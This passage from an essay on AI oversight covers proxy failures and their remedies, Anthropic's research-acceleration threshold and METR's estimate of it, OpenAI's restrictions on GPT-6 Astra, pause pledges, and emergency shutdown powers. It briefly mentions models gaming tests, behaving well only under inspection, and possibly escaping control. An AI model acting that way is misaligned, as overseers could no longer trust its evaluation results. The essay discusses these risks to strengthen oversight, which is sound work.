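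The federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, similarly concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, which the CSB says reduced its attention to rare disasters. More direct evidence was available to both. Twenty-three people had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years, and workers had reported faults in the tower's level gauge before the fatal start-up.

The CSB recommended tracking process safety itself, using leading indicators, such as whether staff complete equipment inspections on time, and lagging ones, such as near misses. The industry later adopted a voluntary standard with four tiers of indicators, from actual accidents to early signs of trouble. The CSB reviewed that standard and found that only the two tiers closest to accidents were standardized, as rates per hour worked. The earlier signs would give more warning, but they are therefore difficult to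 compare between companies.

### Remedies and their costs

Each of these failures has at least a partial remedy, but none is free.

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on noise | Held-out tests | Testers have to keep writing new questions |
| Action on a non-cause, or a saturated test | Rotating measures | Results are harder to compare over time |
| Gaming, or evaluation awareness | Random inspection | Most inspections find nothing |
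| Too much trust in good indicators | Outside testers | Delay, and access to company secrets |
| Readings outside the range anyone has checked | Expiry dates for thresholds | Repeated studies and less certainty for companies |

A *held-out test* uses questions that the developer has never seen. A developer with 20 versions of a model could choose the best using one set of requests and report its score on another. Held-out questions can also expose gaming. If a model scores 80% on published questions and 60% on equally hard secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published questions or something close to them. But questions can leak the first time testers send them to a developer's computers, and outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes.

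*Rotating measures* means replacing tests before developers or models have adapted to them. An overseer could also draw each year's indicators from a larger pool without announcing the choice, so that improving just one wouldn't be enough for a company. Replacing tests of long tasks takes a lot of work. When METR (2026) updated its suite in January, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Timing one expert on each of those 31 would take at least 248 hours. Five months later, the new suite could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. After each change, testers also have to run older models on the new tasks, or they can't tell whether a score changed because of the model or the test.

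In *random inspection*, an overseer picks at random some of the cases that the proxy rates as safe and examines them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 laboratories with clean records are hiding accidents, and an inspection always uncovers them. An overseer who inspects 50 laboratories at random will find two or three offenders on average, and has about a 93% chance of finding at least one. Finding even one shows that a clean record can't be trusted, although most offenders escape. At Davis-Besse, mandatory corrosion inspections at randomly chosen plants would have given inspectors a reason to look at the lid despite the Green rating.

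For AI, the equivalent is to examine a random sample of a model's real work. If any task might be reviewed, the model can't behave well only under inspection. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use of its models with revealing incidents. Reviewing customers' conversations is harder to justify because it intrudes on their privacy, and either kind of review may find a problem only after it has caused harm.

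Testers can build realistic tests from old conversations by having the new model rewrite the last replies. But Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages, the identity of the model that wrote the original replies still affected whether judges thought the conversation was a test.

*Outside testers* are less likely to share a company's confidence in its own numbers, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. It therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Outside testers are also scarce. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the organisation may publish measurements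 some time after a model's release, or skip a model, because its capacity is limited.

An *expiry date* forces a regulator to justify a threshold again or let it lapse. Compute thresholds need one because training keeps getting more efficient, and thresholds on test scores need one because the evidence behind them goes out of date. Suppose a trial with human participants supports a threshold for models up to twice as capable as those it tested. If capability doubles every seven months, the threshold should expire after about seven months. The trial of novices in the previous section needed eight weeks in the laboratory alone, so a regulator would have to start planning the next trial almost as soon as the last one ended. If no rule applied after the expiry date, companies would gain from delaying the new trial, so a stricter threshold should apply by law until the regulator sets a new one.

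## Acting on a warning

American stock exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. Nobody has to weigh the evidence, choose a response or decide when to end it, because the exchanges set the rules in advance. Anyone can check the index. Trading stopped under this rule on four days in March 2020.

Someone who designs a trigger for a catastrophic danger has to decide in advance who judges the evidence, what action follows, how fast, who can check the decision, and how the action ends. These decisions are much harder when experts disagree about what the evidence shows and the response could cost billions of dollars. Anthropic faced these difficulties in 2026 with a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

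### The rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, treats faster AI research as a warning of other dangers. If AI greatly sped up AI research, dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, could arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or if there is "dramatic acceleration". For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the normal pace. The normal pace is either what the company would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial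 part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Twice the pace means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its compute and its efficiency each year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the pace, its effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In July it clarified that the overall pace of progress has to rise. If progress would have slowed by half without AI, and AI tools only restored it to its earlier pace, the threshold would not apply, however much the company depended on AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. It also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

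### Measuring the pace

Anthropic measures progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI's method estimates the ability of each model (C) and the difficulty of each test (D) together, using a formula of this kind:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Because the scale isn't tied to any single test, analysts can add harder tests as the old ones saturate and still compare models released years apart.

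The analyst then plots each model's index value against its date and fits one line to the models before some date and another to those after it. The acceleration is the new slope divided by the old one. If the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration is 1.9. This figure depends as much on the old slope as on the new one. The same recent progress would give an acceleration of 1.6 if the old slope were 12 points a year, and 2.4 if it were 8.

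METR, the testing organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates an acceleration of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the report published with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who track only public models could not have found this.

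The estimate also depends on the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate real progress, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

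METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess, which was very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. The policy compares the pace with what Anthropic would expect without AI, as well as with the past. If other causes supplied 20% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would run at about 1.18 times the old pace, and AI would have raised it by a factor of about 1.6. On that reading, METR's central figures fall short of a doubling, and the overall acceleration would have to reach about 2.7 for AI to have doubled the pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless read the report and the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, in comments quoted by Zvi, so careful readers can disagree about the rule as well as the data.

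### From "less than 2" to "met"

METR had already found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, although it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR asked for evidence that would give earlier warning.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
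|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | AI speeds up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | First filing for its share offering | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Amended filing | Anthropic might meet the threshold imminently |
| 5 November | METR's study and review | The pace has risen about 1.9 times, and the July models may have crossed the threshold |
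| 9 November | Card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at "less than two", which was firmer than the private version that METR read (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

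METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. However, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

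No available measurement could distinguish a 1.97-fold increase in pace from a doubling. If one treats METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution, the chance that the pace had at least doubled was roughly 40 to 50%. Under the rule that weighs the harm from a miss against the harm from a false alarm, that chance would justify acting even if a miss were only twice as bad.

The card for Mythos 5.2 and the filing of the following day can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. The card covered one model. In the filing, Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because it covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

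However, the policy doesn't say how soon the expected doubling must come. A company that expects it next spring and one that expects it in five years could both claim to have met the threshold, or both wait. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

### What lagging indicators did to the timing

Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. A trend's slope can change only after researchers have done the work, trained a model and tested it. In the 2 November filing, the company added that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

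Suppose research suddenly doubles in pace, and an analyst compares progress over the last 12 months with the old rate. After three months, the past year contains nine months at the old pace and three at the new one, so the measured pace is only 1.25 times the old rate. It reaches 1.5 times after six months and 2 times after a full year, even if every measurement is perfect. The time needed to train and test models adds to the delay. METR dates the change in Anthropic's slope to about October 2025, 13 months before the company declared the threshold met.

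Anthropic couldn't have saved all 13 months by paying closer attention. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration, so an alarm then might have been false for the danger the threshold covers. But a lower alert would have helped. In the example, an alert at 1.5 would go off six months before a trigger at 2. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties.

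How much faster employees work is a poor leading indicator, even though it is the obvious one and should change before new models appear. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers, which came partly from informal polls, very weak evidence about the company's pace. A researcher who does half of her work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed finishes all of it only about 1.8 times as fast. She might also spend the time she saves on experiments that aren't worth much.

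### What outsiders could not check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included forecasts of how future models will perform and an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. A decision based on expectation depends most on these two subjects. Readers can examine the slope of the index but not Anthropic's reasons for expecting it to steepen.

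Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the policy as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the acceleration would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risks METR is worried about. He also said the material was commercially sensitive, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

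The roadmap argument is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep it from officials bound to secrecy. Zvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. That would let someone other than the company and its chosen reviewer examine the forecasts without giving them to rivals.

The terms on which outsiders can comment have improved somewhat. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a smaller METR review published in October, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing. For the November reports, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Such disclosures let readers know that something is missing and how much they must take on trust.

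Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company disclosed the decision to investors in a share-offering document. Under US securities law, investors can sue over misleading statements or omissions in such a document, so Anthropic had a strong legal reason to be accurate. Ordinary securities law seems to have produced a clearer public statement than the safety policy did.

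### What followed from the finding

Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do at the threshold. It intends to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers, and to check systematically how its models behave. It plans for its internal testers to find more ways round its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programme do. The company will report on all this and have at least one outside party review the reports.

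These plans specify what action follows a warning better than they specify how fast. The policy sets no deadline for them and leaves the detail to a roadmap of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. On 10 November the company was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. It had therefore decided that the warning was real before it had fully decided how to respond, although a trigger is meant to settle the response in advance.

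Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company should do. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies posing similar risks, the board and the trust have to approve it.

The two people who decide are co-founders with a large financial interest in the outcome. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the offering would value Anthropic at up to about $1.02 trillion, and that the company has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of this is due by September 2027. Anthropic would still have to pay most of those bills if it paused for six months. Despite this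 pressure, it declared the threshold met nine days before its shares were due to start trading, which is some evidence of good faith.

The finding also left it unclear whether Anthropic's duty to obtain a full outside review had begun. The duty applies when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and important parts are missing from the public version. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. The company now says that its own pace has met that threshold, but that its newest released model had not, so the duty might begin only with a later model. Attaching the duty to the finding itself would remove the doubt.

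### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

In a different case, OpenAI acted sooner after its first suspicion. Its safety framework requires safeguards before release if a model reaches the "high" level of a dangerous ability, and also during development if it reaches the "critical" level. For hacking, "critical" roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

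On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stricter controls. The formal finding followed 25 days later, on 1 September. OpenAI began a limited release on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities.

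If the August suspicion had been wrong, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks of unrestricted work. It was right, and OpenAI had controls in place during those weeks. Anthropic would also have acted in August under such a rule, since it had written privately that an acceleration above 2 seemed plausible. Instead, it based its public conclusion on a central estimate just under 2.

The comparison favors OpenAI, because a hacking test provides more direct evidence than an index slope and restricting access is a simple response. OpenAI also judged its own evidence. It found that Astra was at the critical level, then decided within two days that the safeguards were good enough for a release, so the rule changed the conditions of the release but gave nobody outside the company the power to stop it.

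### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy once included a more drastic response. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2025 version required safeguards at a threshold for dramatically faster AI progress, and in it Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, less than nine months before it declared a similar threshold met.

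The company's main reason is that the danger depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexible responses over the old all-or-nothing trigger.

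Whether this holds depends on how much a pause would change what the others do. Suppose four developers each add a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 4%. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls to about 3%. The pause would make the world less safe only if the other three became more than a third riskier on average. That could happen if the careful company's research and example restrain its rivals. Anthropic says they do, but the effect would be very hard to measure, and every developer in a race has a reason to believe that it restrains the others.

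Critics also object to how Anthropic made the change. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A pledge to pause is most useful when the company has strong reasons to continue. If the company can withdraw the pledge as that point approaches, employees, customers and lawmakers would be unwise to plan around it. Anthropic could answer that it gave notice before the threshold applied, and that breaking a rigid promise later would have been worse.

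Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This delay can end when the company has made that argument or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's progress could end the delay without anyone having made the model safer. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and its own protections are worse. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause but doesn't promise one.

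### An emergency power to shut systems down

A government could make every competitor stop at once, which would answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone. In November 2026, California's advisers recommended an emergency shutdown power alongside the cap on automated AI research. Legislators writing such a power into law will have to decide how much evidence an official needs to use it and who can overrule the official.

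Under US surface mining law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger to the public must immediately order the mine to stop the dangerous work. A danger is imminent if a reasonable person would refuse to expose himself to it. The mine owner can ask for temporary relief, and the government must answer within five days. The order ends when officials find that the owner has fixed the problem, or when they or a court cancel it. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld these orders even though the hearing comes after the work has stopped, because the danger was urgent and the review was prompt.

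Nobody can see that an AI system is about to escape control the way an inspector can see that a dam is about to fail. If the state had to prove that harm was imminent before shutting down a model, it might not be able to act until an attack like the one on Hugging Face had started. If it only had to show that harm was possible, it could shut down any advanced model. A standard between the two might let officials act when a company has passed a published danger level and can't show that its safeguards work. It makes sense for the company to carry that burden because it holds most of the evidence.

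The amount of evidence required should also depend on what the order stops. Suspending one training run does far less harm than cutting off a model that hospitals and banks use every day, so officials could require less proof for it. An order that expires after a short period, such as 14 days, unless a judge extends it would limit the damage from a false alarm and force the state to collect better evidence quickly. The judge would need technical advisers and secure access to the company's data to avoid simply siding with the experts who sounded more confident.

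No such power can recall a model that thieves have copied or that its developer has published. California could also stop only the developers within its jurisdiction, and the objection about competitors would apply again if the most advanced developers were elsewhere. The power is most useful against a danger inside a large company that still controls its computers.

### Automatic triggers or judgement

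Share exchanges can use an automatic trigger because everyone agrees on the price and a 15-minute halt does little harm. Supporters of automatic triggers for AI argue that people deciding under commercial pressure can always find a reason to wait, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether the reason is good. They say a fixed rule would prevent a company from describing a result of 1.97 as "less than 2" in August, then finding three months later that it had met the threshold by another route.

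But an automatic trigger requires a good measure, and Anthropic's experience shows how quickly a measure can go out of date. Its original 2023 policy tied stricter safeguards to a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not justify those safeguards, and turned the trigger into a checkpoint that called for more testing. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or give a warning much too early. These decisions may have been right, but Anthropic wrote the rule, interpreted it and benefited from relaxing it.

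People may also change their behaviour as an automatic trigger approaches. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before the halt, and on the fourth day of trading the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The government suspended the rule that evening. An AI company that knows a pause will begin at a certain score might similarly hurry to finish a training run first, or delay the test.

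For research acceleration, if a rule had triggered automatically at 2, whoever chose the statistical method could also have determined whether it triggered, since reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. No automatic rule can act on an expectation, because someone has to make the forecast.

A designer can make the first, less burdensome step automatic and leave the more burdensome one to judgement. Suppose a company had to give an outside reviewer its unredacted data within seven days whenever any method on an agreed list showed an acceleration above 1.5. The reviewer would then have 30 days to decide whether the pace had doubled. If the reviewer missed the deadline, stricter security and monitoring would apply until there was a decision, so the company would not benefit from delay.

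Under this rule, the 1.97 in Anthropic's August report would have started the process by the middle of that month. The reviewer's answer would have been due in late September, about seven weeks before Anthropic announced its own answer. The reviewer might well have decided that the pace had not yet doubled, but Anthropic would still have had to show its evidence to someone it couldn't overrule.
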